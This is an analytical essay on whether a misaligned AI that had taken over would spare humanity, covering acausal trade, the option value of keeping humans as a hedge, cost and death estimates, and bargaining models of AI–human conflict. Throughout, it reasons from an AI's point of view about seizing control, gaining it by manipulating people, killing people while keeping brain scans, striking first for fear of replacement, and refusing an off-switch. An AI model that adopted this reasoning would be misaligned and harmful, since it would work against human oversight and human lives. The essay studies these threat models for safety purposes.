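Later, while discussing the terms of a bet, Matolcsi convinced Soares that an AI should accept the simulators' offer as long as the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs want the same kinds of things as real ones.

Soares still thinks the hidden test is unnecessary, because aliens who met the AI could buy the humans from it for a star and give them another star to live on. Some might do so out of kindness or because of an agreement, but others would have strange purposes, so he expects the result to be weird rather than nice. An AI hoping for such a sale could also scan people's brains, kill them and keep the scans. Matolcsi's higher price for living people is meant to discourage this, but other buyers might not care whether they get living people or scans.

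Neither version would do much to prevent a takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning. Raising that chance by one in a billion would be worth about 20 galaxies to an AI that could otherwise reach none of them, far more than ten planets. The simulations might lead it to spare the survivors, who would still have lost control of everything beyond Earth.

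### Cooperation without contact

Similar AIs on Earth might conspire without communicating, because each one's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. In a large enough universe, the same could be true of AIs too far apart ever to meet, even if no simulation is involved.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another, too far away ever to contact, wants staples. Each can make 3 units of what the other wants by giving up 1 unit of what it wants itself. A causal reasoner keeps its unit, because nothing it does can affect the other AI. An evidential reasoner gives up the unit if doing so raises, by more than 1/3, its estimate of the probability that the other AI will do the same.

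More elaborate deals are possible if the agents can predict each other in detail. The blog Slate Star Codex describes two agents with perfect models of each other's brains, who can each run the same negotiation privately and be confident of reaching the same result. *Acausal normalcy* argues that agents could reach agreement more efficiently by writing proofs about each other instead of simulating each other.

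This restraint wouldn't automatically extend to humans. The AI that wants staples gains nothing when people on Earth survive, so it has no reason to ask for their survival. Some other party would have to want humans spared and have something to offer in return.

Soares argues that humans are in a poor position to make such a deal themselves. Suppose developers release an AI because they guess there is a 50% chance that it will later share half the universe with them. They would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise and can double its share by breaking it. For the deal to work, humans would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its word. People with that much understanding could probably build a safe AI instead.

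Commenters on Matolcsi's essay discussed another possible source of payment, a kind of insurance pool in which civilizations that kept control of their AIs would pay to rescue those that did not. Soares expects the premiums to be high, because many members would probably lose control for the same reasons. He also suspects that distant rescuers would find it simpler to recreate the dead in their own simulations, which would give the AI on Earth no reason to hold back.

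Philosophers also dispute whether an AI should reason this way. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, discusses a puzzle with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever they contain, yet people who take only the second usually end up far richer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is rational to take only the second box, while the reviewer thinks it is rational to take both.

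Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who follow such decision theories will not necessarily acquire more resources than others. The AI that takes over might be a causal reasoner, and the choices of distant AIs would then be irrelevant to it. An evidential reasoner might not be merciful either. If it believed that ruthless AIs were the ones that usually survived, it could treat its own ruthlessness as evidence that it would survive.

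## What is it worth to an AI to keep humans as a hedge?

An AI that expected nothing from aliens or simulators might still spare humans in case it needed them later. Extinction is permanent, so an AI unsure how useful humans were to it might keep them alive until it knew more, even if it expected them to be of no use.

### The value of waiting

Economists studied this kind of choice in debates about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land whose future value is uncertain and whose development is irreversible. An owner who waits can learn more before deciding whether to develop it.

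Suppose an AI must spend 1 unit of resources to keep humans until it finds out whether it needs them. They have a 1% chance of being worth 200 units and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. Keeping them is worth 2 units on average, so the AI should be willing to spend 1.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if keeping humans permanently is not. Suppose it would cost another 5 units to go on keeping them after the AI finds out:

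| What the AI does | Average result for the AI |
|---|---|
| Kills humans now | 0 |
| Commits to keeping them permanently | −4 |
| Keeps them until it finds out, then decides | 0.95 |

The third policy is best because the AI pays the extra 5 units only in the 1% of cases where humans are worth 200. If V is what humans turn out to be worth, minus the cost of continuing to keep them, the option value of waiting is

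E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the result for an AI that learns V before deciding, and the second is for one that decides beforehand. In the example, the option value is 1.95 − 0 = 1.95 units, which is more than the 1 unit it costs to wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this difference is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk.

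The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting gains nothing if the decision-maker will never learn anything relevant. It also shows that waiting is better than promising to preserve something forever if destroying it might later prove worthwhile. An AI that kept humans only as a hedge would therefore have a reason to refuse any permanent guarantee of their safety, since in 99 cases out of 100 it would find that it did not need them.

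The hedge would also lose value each time the AI managed without people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a need for humans exists and, if it does, an even chance that it appears in each century. Keeping humans costs 0.5 units a century, and they are worth 200 if the need appears. Keeping them is worth 1 unit on average in the first century, just over 0.5 in the second, and about 0.25 in the third, so the AI would stop keeping humans as a hedge after two hundred years.

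### What might an AI need humans for?

In the early 2010s, a researcher surveying the literature on AI risk asked an online forum for arguments that AI would always need something only humans have. The researcher wanted arguments that killing people would destroy something irreplaceable, rather than that trading with them would be profitable. Few turned up. Samuel Butler had argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce, but an AI that can build its own factories doesn't need that help. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued that human minds can recognize mathematical truths that no machine can prove. A commenter replied that even if Lucas were right, an unproved theorem would hardly make an AI regret killing everyone.

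The more serious suggestions concern events that an AI could not rule out, such as a failure that disables all its machines at once. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told an interviewer that humans could serve as a backup, since they would rebuild advanced technology if the machines disappeared. In a 2025 essay, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody imagines people as caretakers who would repair an AI's equipment after a severe solar flare or a worldwide malfunction.

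Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of such a failure and a 10% chance that people would then restart the AI. Humans would save it in one case in 10,000, which could be worth a lot to an AI with a galaxy to lose. But people would have to want to restart the system that had conquered them, even though they could build one they liked better. They would also have to survive the failure, which would be difficult if machines had been growing their food.

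An AI might also want information. A participant in the forum discussion argued that many kinds of superintelligence would study their own origins to predict what aliens might be like. Human history would be an important clue, and impossible to recover if lost. Others replied that a single generation of humans would provide more than enough data, and that the AI could learn as much by studying other AIs or creating new life forms to experiment on. One pointed out that such research would not protect anyone's quality of life, because a faithful reconstruction of history would include its famines and short lives.

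People could also be *bargaining assets*. Aliens or simulators might trade for them, and so might an AI loyal to humans, if one survived the war. The conqueror could offer to release its human prisoners in return for territory, or threaten to kill them if attacked. Prisoners would be useful for bargaining only while someone who cared about them still had something to offer.

Finally, an AI might *doubt its own goals*. Training can leave a system with a confused mixture of aims, and it might not know which it would still hold after thinking them through. If it might come to value the people it was about to kill, it would have a reason to finish thinking first. But an AI that thinks much faster than people might need only days to do so.

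### Cheaper substitutes

Even if one of these needs arose, keeping people alive might not be the best way to meet it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in "Will AI find us useful to keep around?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted varied perspectives, it could design minds that were far more varied than human ones and used less energy.

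| Reason to keep humans | Possible substitute | What living people might add |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of all machines | Dormant machines of several designs, some of them far from Earth | A backup that shares no hardware or software with the AI |
| Missing information | Archives, genomes, brain scans, simulations | Answers to questions that nobody thought to record |
| Something to trade | Brain scans | A higher price from buyers who want living people |
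| Doubt about its goals | Brain scans that it could run later | The people themselves, if it turns out to care about them |

In the first example, humans had a 1% chance of being worth 200 units, and keeping them used up 1 unit. If archives, genomes and simulations provided 90% of that value, living humans would add only 20 units if needed, or 0.2 on average, so the AI would lose 0.8 units by keeping them. Keeping people alive would be a net loss whenever the substitutes provided more than half of the value.

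Good enough records could also make killing people less irreversible for the AI, although the people killed would stay dead. The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a new forest can grow where an old one was cleared. An AI with stored genomes and the technology to raise children from them could bring the species back and teach the new people from the archives, so it would have much less reason to keep the original population.

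An AI could keep records of humans without being kind to them. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI that valued its history might preserve human brains in amber or store a digital description of their atoms. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to remove the suffering of wild animals.

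Making substitutes for humans takes time, and a new AI might be unable to scan eight billion brains. Some writers conclude that it would have to keep people alive at first, and that by the time it could scan them, it would be so rich that killing them would gain it almost nothing. But a few thousand scans might satisfy most of its curiosity, and humans would be most dangerous to it in that early period.

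Even if humans are inefficient, they may still be worth keeping. An AI can keep both archives and people, so people need only add more than it takes to keep them. If that took 0.01 units instead of 1, the remaining 0.2 units would be ample.

### What would sparing humans cost?

An AI that could expand into space would probably give up very little by keeping humans alive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on environments and animals they will never see. Christiano argues that the important question is therefore whether an AI would care about humans even slightly, for any reason.

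Keeping humans alive would hold the AI back mainly by slowing its growth, because it would have to stop its factories and power plants from making Earth unlivable. Christiano guesses that this would delay its expansion by roughly a month. A delay that long would permanently cut it off from about one part in 60 billion of the universe it could otherwise reach.

An AI would also give up little on this scale by leaving humans land and energy. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would lose only that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight.

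Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reaches similar figures and distinguishes three levels of protection. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would take less. Running digital copies of them might take only about a trillionth. An AI with a very weak reason to keep humans might choose to copy them, which Greenblatt counts as killing them if it is done against their will.

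These fractions would be much larger for some AIs. An AI that wanted to turn Earth into a giant computer would have to give up much of its goal to leave people room to live. For one that discounted the future by 5% a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it expected by about 0.4%.

Competition could also make it harder for an AI to spare humans, since an AI that lost a month protecting them would fall behind its rivals. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a few days' advantage matters far more to one competitor than to AIs as a whole.

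Surviving humans might also build a rival AI. If leaving them alive added a one-in-10,000 chance that the AI would lose everything, that risk would cancel their value as a backup in the earlier example. The expected loss would also be 100,000 times as large as the loss from giving up a billionth of its resources. Soares argues that taking people apart for materials would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt to build a rival.

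Christiano thinks an advanced civilization could reduce the danger to much less than one in a billion by spending under a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the exchange suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, which might take no more energy than feeding the person. This seems right for an AI that has already secured control, but a weaker one might not have enough guards.

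### Estimates of how many people would die

An AI may neglect even a priority that takes few resources. Greenblatt points out in his notes that people and organizations are usually bad at pursuing very small goals unrelated to their main work. An AI might likewise recognize that humans were worth keeping but never get around to protecting them.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that a misaligned AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because others would compensate it. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, which leaves a 70% chance that the AI would have a motive and that it would be enough. He also estimates a 30% chance that the motive would be much stronger, enough to justify spending more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Needing humans as a hedge would be a further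 motive.

His estimate of roughly 50% expected deaths combines several dangers. He gives a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction, from an AI that actively wants people dead. If industrial growth does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

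A reader who accepted much of this reasoning put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to keep humans at no more than 10–15%. If Greenblatt's other assumption is unchanged, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 70% to about 10%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what AIs would want and who might reward them, and there is very little evidence about either.

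Another critic, Levin, argued in 2026 that the result would probably be either few deaths or nearly total extermination. Levin put the overall chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people at only 8%, and expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover. People would fight back before industry boiled the oceans, and an AI that was winning would try to eliminate the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids tend to keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly.

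Levin also compares a takeover to fatal airliner crashes, which often kill everyone and rarely kill about half. This comparison is weaker because an AI that wanted a hedge could deliberately keep some people alive, while nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash. Levin allows for this by counting a tiny population in zoo-like conditions together with extinction, at a combined 29%.

Levin's doubt about AI rationality is more damaging to the hedging argument, because the option value of keeping humans would not restrain an AI that never calculated it. He argues that when current systems defy people, they have often slipped into a deluded or malicious persona.

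Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out human survival either, but they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?"). This depends on their view that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. If it did, the chance of survival would be much greater, because sparing people would take few resources.

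### A small captive population

Hedging gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but almost no reason to leave them in control. An AI that conquered humanity and kept everyone alive would still have living minds as an archive, prisoners to trade and the chance to reconsider its goals. The war would reduce the hedge's value only if it might accidentally kill everyone. If the hedge is worth 2 units and a war has a 5% chance of causing extinction, the expected loss is 0.1 units.

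The AI would not need to keep everyone alive as a hedge. Suppose it gains 2 units of value from keeping all eight billion people but loses 1 unit by doing so, while keeping only 10,000 people loses it 0.001 units. If the smaller group provides nearly all of the value, the AI's net gain is about 1.999 units from keeping 10,000 people and only 1 from keeping everyone. Each additional person would need resources and might sabotage the AI, and would add little that it could not learn from the others.

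Nobody expects a conqueror to reason this way. In the essay, the AI keeps as few caretakers as possible, controls whether they have children and raises them to fear life without the AI. It also keeps them comfortable, because contented people are less likely to rebel and have a reason to repair the machines they depend on.

Such tight control could defeat the purpose of keeping a backup. People who had never made a decision for themselves might be unable to improvise after a disaster, and people who relied on the AI for food might starve before they could repair anything. An AI that took this risk seriously would want captives who could farm, use tools and solve problems without its help. It could let them run their own affairs on a guarded island while controlling the rest of the planet.

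## How large a settlement could these costs secure for humans?

Humans can secure at most (1 − p) + a in a settlement, where 1 − p is the AI's chance of losing a war and a is what fighting would cost it. Nobody can measure either term for an AI that does not exist yet, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate how much the cap could vary and which cost matters most in each situation.

### Three cases

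The prize is worth 100 points to the AI in every case. The prize is Earth and its industry for an AI about as strong as humanity, and for a dominant AI with rivals. It is the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach for a dominant AI that has no rivals and wants the resources of space.

| | About as strong as humanity | Dominant, with rivals | Dominant, no rivals, wants space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
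| Risk of defeat (1 − p) | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Destroyed equipment and data | 10 | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rivals and allies of humanity | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Reputation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lost hedge, if the war kills everyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| **Most humans can hold** | **69.1** | **22.1** | **0.11** |

For an AI about as strong as humanity, the main reason to avoid a conflict is the risk of losing it. Even if fighting did the AI no other harm, that risk could secure humans a settlement worth half of what is at stake.

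Writers who favor making deals with misaligned AI give a similar example. An AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and a further 10% chance of destroying it by accident. It offers not to try in return for 25% of everything. War would give the AI 20% on average and humans 70%, so both sides would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 20% and 30%. The AI's request is in the middle of that range. If humans could show that its real chance of success was only 5%, the range would fall to between 5% and 15%.

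For the dominant AI with rivals, the largest cost is the risk that those rivals attack while the war has weakened it. If the rivals agreed to share the spoils instead, the cap would fall from about 22 points to 12.

The dominant AI without rivals has nobody to punish it or to bargain with later. It would lose only a millionth of a percentage point from fifty years of rebuilding. Humans could hold at most 0.11% of the prize, or about 22 million galaxies. Nearly all of that cap comes from the AI's one-in-1,000 chance of losing.

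Suppose this AI were so strong that its chance of losing, including to later revolts, was one in a billion. Avoiding the risk of defeat would then be worth only 20 galaxies to it, while fifty years of rebuilding would put about 150 out of reach. Physical damage would become its largest loss, and the settlement would be capped at about 170 galaxies. Any delay the settlement imposed would count against this total, so if humans held up the AI's expansion for ten years, they would use up about 30 of the 170.

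When an AI is nearly certain to win, a slightly better defense can nearly double what humans can hold. Raising the AI's risk of defeat from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the cap from 0.11 points to 0.21. Work on security and on detecting misaligned AI could therefore improve the terms of a deal even if it could not make a human victory likely.

These figures are upper limits, and humans would get less if the AI made the final offer. In another example from work that favors deals, an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning offers humans 0.05% of the reachable universe, half the 0.1% that its risk of defeat alone would justify.

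### What each cost protects

A settlement might protect human control, human lives or both, and the five costs do not protect them equally.

| Cost | What it mainly deters | How large it could be | What makes it fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed equipment and data | Attack | Years of lost growth, which matter a lot to an impatient AI and very little to a patient one that wants space | Backups, spare parts, dispersed factories, a quick victory |
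| Defeat or sabotage | Attack and seizure of control, though it can encourage killing once a war has begun | Up to almost everything the AI could gain | Escape from its developers, growing strength, disarming humans |
| Rivals and allies of humanity | Attack and seizure of control | Larger than all the other costs together if a rival is nearly as strong | One AI pulling far ahead, or a deal to divide human property |
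| Reputation | Breaking a settlement, and killing people who have surrendered | Up to the value of the AI's later deals | No later partners, enforceable contracts, a shared rule that humans don't count |
| Lost hedge | Killing everyone | Usually small, and a few thousand people may be enough | Archives, brain scans, backup machines |

An AI would compare a settlement with its best way of taking control, which might not be war. Suppose the dominant AI with rivals could gain control quietly by manipulating people, with the same 95% chance of success. It would avoid the 4 points of physical damage and the small risk of killing everyone. If its rivals were also slower to notice, it might lose 5 points to their response instead of 10. The cap would fall from 22.1 points to 13. Humans who prepared only for open war could therefore have less bargaining power than they expected.

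### Does the cap vanish as AI gets stronger?

Goldstein applies the bargaining model only to what he calls a wide "middle" of AI capabilities, because he expects the costs of fighting to shrink as the gap in power grows. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how states might avoid war, argues that even a country almost certain to win would prefer some settlement to fighting. These positions are compatible, because that settlement could leave the other side with next to nothing.

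Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI training startup Mechanize, draws a more hopeful conclusion about the same limit. He says a powerful AI could try to seize everyone's property, or it could trade, obey the law and become very rich. He argues that as conquest gets easier, the AI also has less to gain by it, because weak humans are no threat and compromise already serves the AI well. Even a small cost of fighting could then be enough to keep the peace. Goldstein says that a discussion between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired his paper.

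Whether Barnett is right depends on what the AI gets from the compromise. If its share in peace is x, attacking gains it

(p − a) − x.

Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 points by fighting, so war is worth 99.8 points to it.

| AI's share in peace | Humans' share | What the AI gains by attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 39.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.8 |
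| 99.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Attacking is worthwhile for the AI unless humans hold 0.2 points or less. If humans keep 40 points while the AI gets stronger, it gains more from attacking because it is more likely to win those points. Barnett's argument therefore works only if the compromise already gives the AI nearly everything. He and Goldstein both describe the same limit, which is that small costs can protect only a small human share.

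Barnett's argument does better if the AI grows rich in peace. Suppose humans own 100 units and the AI owns W units, all of which it would lose in a defeat. Leaving other costs aside, it should attack only if

p × 100 > (1 − p) × W.

If humans own 100 units of property and the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning, attacking would gain it 99.9 units on average. An AI with 1,000 units of its own would lose 1 unit on average, so it should attack. An AI with 100,000 units would lose 100 on average, so it should keep the peace. Humans would be just as rich in the second case as in the first, but their share of the total would have fallen to 0.1%.

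This protection lasts only if the AI's wealth grows faster than its risk of defeat shrinks. If the AI with 100,000 units had a 99.99% chance of winning, its average loss would be only 10 units, and conquest would be worthwhile again. The most dangerous time would be when the AI was already strong but humans still owned most of the world.

Barnett's proposal to let AIs own property and earn wages could shorten that period. But the AI might need to acquire enormous wealth before peace was better for it than conflict, and another participant in these discussions doubted that so much power could change hands peacefully within a few years.

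### Could people live on a tiny share?

If these costs can secure only a small share of resources for humans, the total amount of resources becomes crucial. Barnett has suggested that humans could still be well off with a very small share. In an online exchange, a critic replied that keeping today's population at even a moderate standard of living would take far more than 0.01% of the resources now available.

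The critic said people would need more than 5% of the world's land even if everyone lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, which has about 1,300 people per square kilometer. At that density, 8.2 billion people would need about 6.3 million square kilometers, roughly 4% of all land or 6% of habitable land, so the critic's figure is about right. This density counts Bangladesh's farmland as well as its towns, though the country imports some of its food. Farming now takes up about a third of all land, and the critic expected reducing this to take many years.

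People also use nearly everything that the world's mines, wells and farms produce. If an AI took most of that output for its own projects, living standards would fall unless production grew very quickly. According to the critic, more than 6.5 billion people already live on less than $30 a day, roughly the poverty line in rich countries.

The critic accepted that an AI might well prefer a deal to a war, but argued that the deal could leave people much worse off than they are now. Barnett does not think a deal is certain either. According to the critic, Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the economy this century.

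Both sides can be right about 0.01%, because it is a share of different things:

| What humans get 0.01% of | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earth's land | 1.8 square meters per person, about the size of a single mattress |
| The power humanity controls now | 0.15 watts per person, enough for a very small light |
| The Sun's output | Nearly 5 trillion watts per person, about 40% of what all of humanity controls now |
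| Galaxies within reach | 2 million galaxies |

A settlement that promised humans 0.01% of everything would kill them if it applied to Earth in its first year, but it would be extremely generous if they could survive until the AI had expanded across space.

The cap also measures property by its value to the AI, which may differ greatly from its value to people. An AI that planned to build mainly from asteroids might value all of Earth's farmland at 0.05 points out of 100, so humans could keep every farm under a cap of 0.11 points. But if the AI wanted to turn Earth itself into a computer, the same farmland might be worth 30 points to it, and the same cap would protect almost none of it.

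### Paying for the early years

An AI might give up a large part of Earth at first without losing much of what it eventually wants. Suppose it leaves humans a fifth of the land, energy and materials it could otherwise use, and its industry doubles every year. Starting with the other four-fifths sets it back by about a third of a doubling, or four months. The delay would put roughly one galaxy out of 20 billion beyond its reach. Even the very strong AI with a cap of 170 galaxies would rather lose one galaxy than fight.

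Near-equal rivals make war riskier for an attacker, but they also give the AI more to lose by making this concession. If the rivals left humans nothing, the concession would keep the AI 20% smaller relative to them than it could have been.

Impatience can also both harm and help humans. An impatient AI loses more by slowing down to protect people, but Redwood Research points out that it has less reason to want a takeover and is more likely to accept a deal, because much of the value of victory would arrive late. For example, an AI might have a 95% chance of winning 100 points, but only after ten years of fighting and rebuilding. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, war is worth about 58 points to it today. A settlement that gave the AI its share immediately could leave humans with up to 42 points, compared with 5 if the AI did not discount the future. Both figures leave out other costs.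 To offer such a settlement, humans would have to own something the AI could use right away, such as computing hardware or power stations.

An AI that had expanded through the solar system would not provide for people on Earth merely because their needs looked trivial to it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares asking an AI to spare Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for about $77. That is the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's output, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it.

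The comparison to a billionaire is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to spare humans just because doing so would take only a small share of its resources. It is a weaker objection to a settlement based on the costs of conflict. A billionaire who ignores requests for $77 might still pay that much to settle a lawsuit that would cost him $10,000 to win. Similarly, an AI would have reason to settle if it would lose more by refusing than by giving up the sunlight.

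The AI might have nothing left to fear from humans by the time Earth's sunlight was at stake. One calculation considers a swarm of mirrors that takes about thirty years to build around the Sun. Earth's sunlight would hardly change for the first 27 years, and most of the loss would come in the last two or three. The AI could leave a gap for Earth, but it would not have to decide whether to do so until it already had decades of industry in space.

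Land, food and clean air would be at stake much earlier, when the AI might still be vulnerable. Humans would therefore need to bargain for the sunlight at the same time as the land, while they could still harm the AI if it refused. They would also need some reason to believe the AI would honor the agreement decades later.

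## Why might these costs fail to prevent a takeover?

War can break out even when it is ruinous for both sides. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. Each side that attacks aims to defeat the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
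| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. The war destroys two thirds of the total value, but neither side could have done better by holding back alone.

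This result depends on the assumptions behind the numbers. Offense has the advantage, so attacking is better than defending. Nobody can enforce a promise of restraint, and current law treats an AI as property that its owner may delete.

Suppose better defenses cut the value of a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500. This produces an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to attack if the other attacks. With these numbers, peace is possible, but only if each side trusts the other enough to put the chance of an attack below one in three.

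A smaller increase in the cost of attacking might not help. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that limits how badly humans may treat an AI that obeys them. The AI would have to get more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans would have to get more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If they have 5,000 to divide, giving the AI 1,500 and the humans 3,500 satisfies both. If the higher cost reduces the value of a one-sided attack to 3,999, the total to divide also falls to 3,999, and no split satisfies both. Attacking is still each side's best move, and the law is no longer a possible remedy.

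The bargaining model gives more reason for hope because the two sides can agree on a division that both prefer to war. Goldstein argues that three obstacles to such agreements are especially likely between AIs and humans: disagreement about who would win, changes in relative strength, and a lack of obvious limits on fighting.

### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range assumes that both sides agree on the AI's chance of winning. Suppose 100 points are at stake, and the AI puts its chance at 99% while humans put it at 50%. If war would cost the AI 10 points and humans 3, the AI will accept no less than 89 points and humans no less than 47. These minimums add up to 136 points, more than the 100 available, so no settlement satisfies both sides.

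A settlement is possible only if the combined costs of war are at least as large as the gap between the two sides' estimates of the AI's chance of winning. Here the gap is 49 points. With combined costs of only 13 points, humans would have to put the AI's chance at 86% or more before any deal could satisfy both sides.

Disagreement causes this problem only when each side rates its own chances higher than its opponent rates them. If humans overestimated the AI, they would concede too much, but there would be no war.

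Goldstein gives several reasons to expect errors. An AI's test score can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and the fighting might be mostly digital. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in new situations, and nobody can read their plans from their internal numbers.

These difficulties might affect both sides equally, leaving them uncertain but in agreement. Goldstein thinks disagreement is more likely, because AIs and humans may analyze the same evidence differently. Some leaders may also assume that an AI can never be more than a tool, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

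The AI could try to correct a human mistake by explaining how it would win. But if its plan relied on a flaw in the software that runs power grids, proving the flaw existed would let humans fix it. Humans would have the same problem with a hidden off-switch. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so the other cannot simply believe what it hears. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), more capable AI may not solve such problems by default, because the problems come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

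Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AIs. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs broad privacy rights, partly because secrecy would make their strength harder to judge. More accurate estimates could keep humans from rejecting the best deal they were going to get, though they would not make humans stronger.

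### Changes in relative strength

Even if the two sides agree about the present, a settlement may fail because one is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI will divide 100 points now and another 400 later, after the economy has grown. A war now would decide who gets both amounts and destroy a fifth of each. Humans have a 60% chance of winning today but will have only a 5% chance later.

Fighting now is worth 240 points to humans (0.6 × 0.8 × 500). If they wait, the AI could get 304 points by fighting later (0.95 × 0.8 × 400), so humans can keep at most 96 of the 400. Even if the AI gave them all 100 points today, they would have only 196 in total, so they do better to attack. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, as it would if it feared replacement.

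War now is worth only 160 points to the AI, so both sides would prefer an even split of the 500. But to honor that split, the AI would have to accept at most 250 of the later 400 points when it could get 304 by fighting. Humans therefore have no reason to believe its promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it.

High enough costs can solve the problem. In this example, war would have to destroy about 26.5% of everything, instead of 20%, before waiting could be as good for humans as attacking. A slower shift in power would also help. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 40% to 50%, humans could count on at least 160 points later. If they also got all 100 points today, they would have at least 260, more than the 240 they expect from war.

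Goldstein expects the change to be fast. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities appear suddenly. AIs that help build better AIs could speed up the change further. He cites research suggesting that sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, because the declining side has less time to find allies or negotiate. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

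Some deals themselves change the balance of power. Suppose an AI with a 95% chance of winning a war agrees to take 88 of 100 points and let humans install an off-switch. If the switch cuts its chance of winning to 30% and it would still lose 10 points by fighting, war is worth only 20 points to it. Humans could then reduce its share from 88 to 20 without giving it a reason to fight, so the AI would be unwise to accept the switch. Letting the AI improve itself creates the opposite problem, because humans would be agreeing to make it stronger.

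### No obvious place to stop

Goldstein's third obstacle mainly affects how far a war spreads. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the fighting only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with *focal points*, solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion. A river or coastline makes a good boundary because crossing it is unmistakable. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons works the same way. A limit of exactly 200 bombs a day would be much less stable, because nothing distinguishes 200 from 210.

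Many limits on war depend on the two sides being alike. Armies may spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but an AI may have no civilians, since any of its copies might be able to fight. Biological weapons could kill people without harming the AI, so it would gain nothing from a mutual ban. Its data centers might also be inside human cities, where it would be hard for humans to attack them without endangering the residents.

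Goldstein suggests deliberately creating limits. Governments could give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, or clearly separate civilian AIs from military ones. They could also publish a list that matches each human city with a particular group of computers, so that an AI would know exactly which computers it would lose by destroying a city. Goldstein adapts this idea from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard.

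An AI that needs no human workers might be easier to deal with in this respect than the AIs Goldstein has in mind. It would need mines, factories and power stations of its own, so it would have physical territory to defend. Both sides could recognize a border around that territory, although it would do little to limit cyberattacks.

### Making a settlement hold

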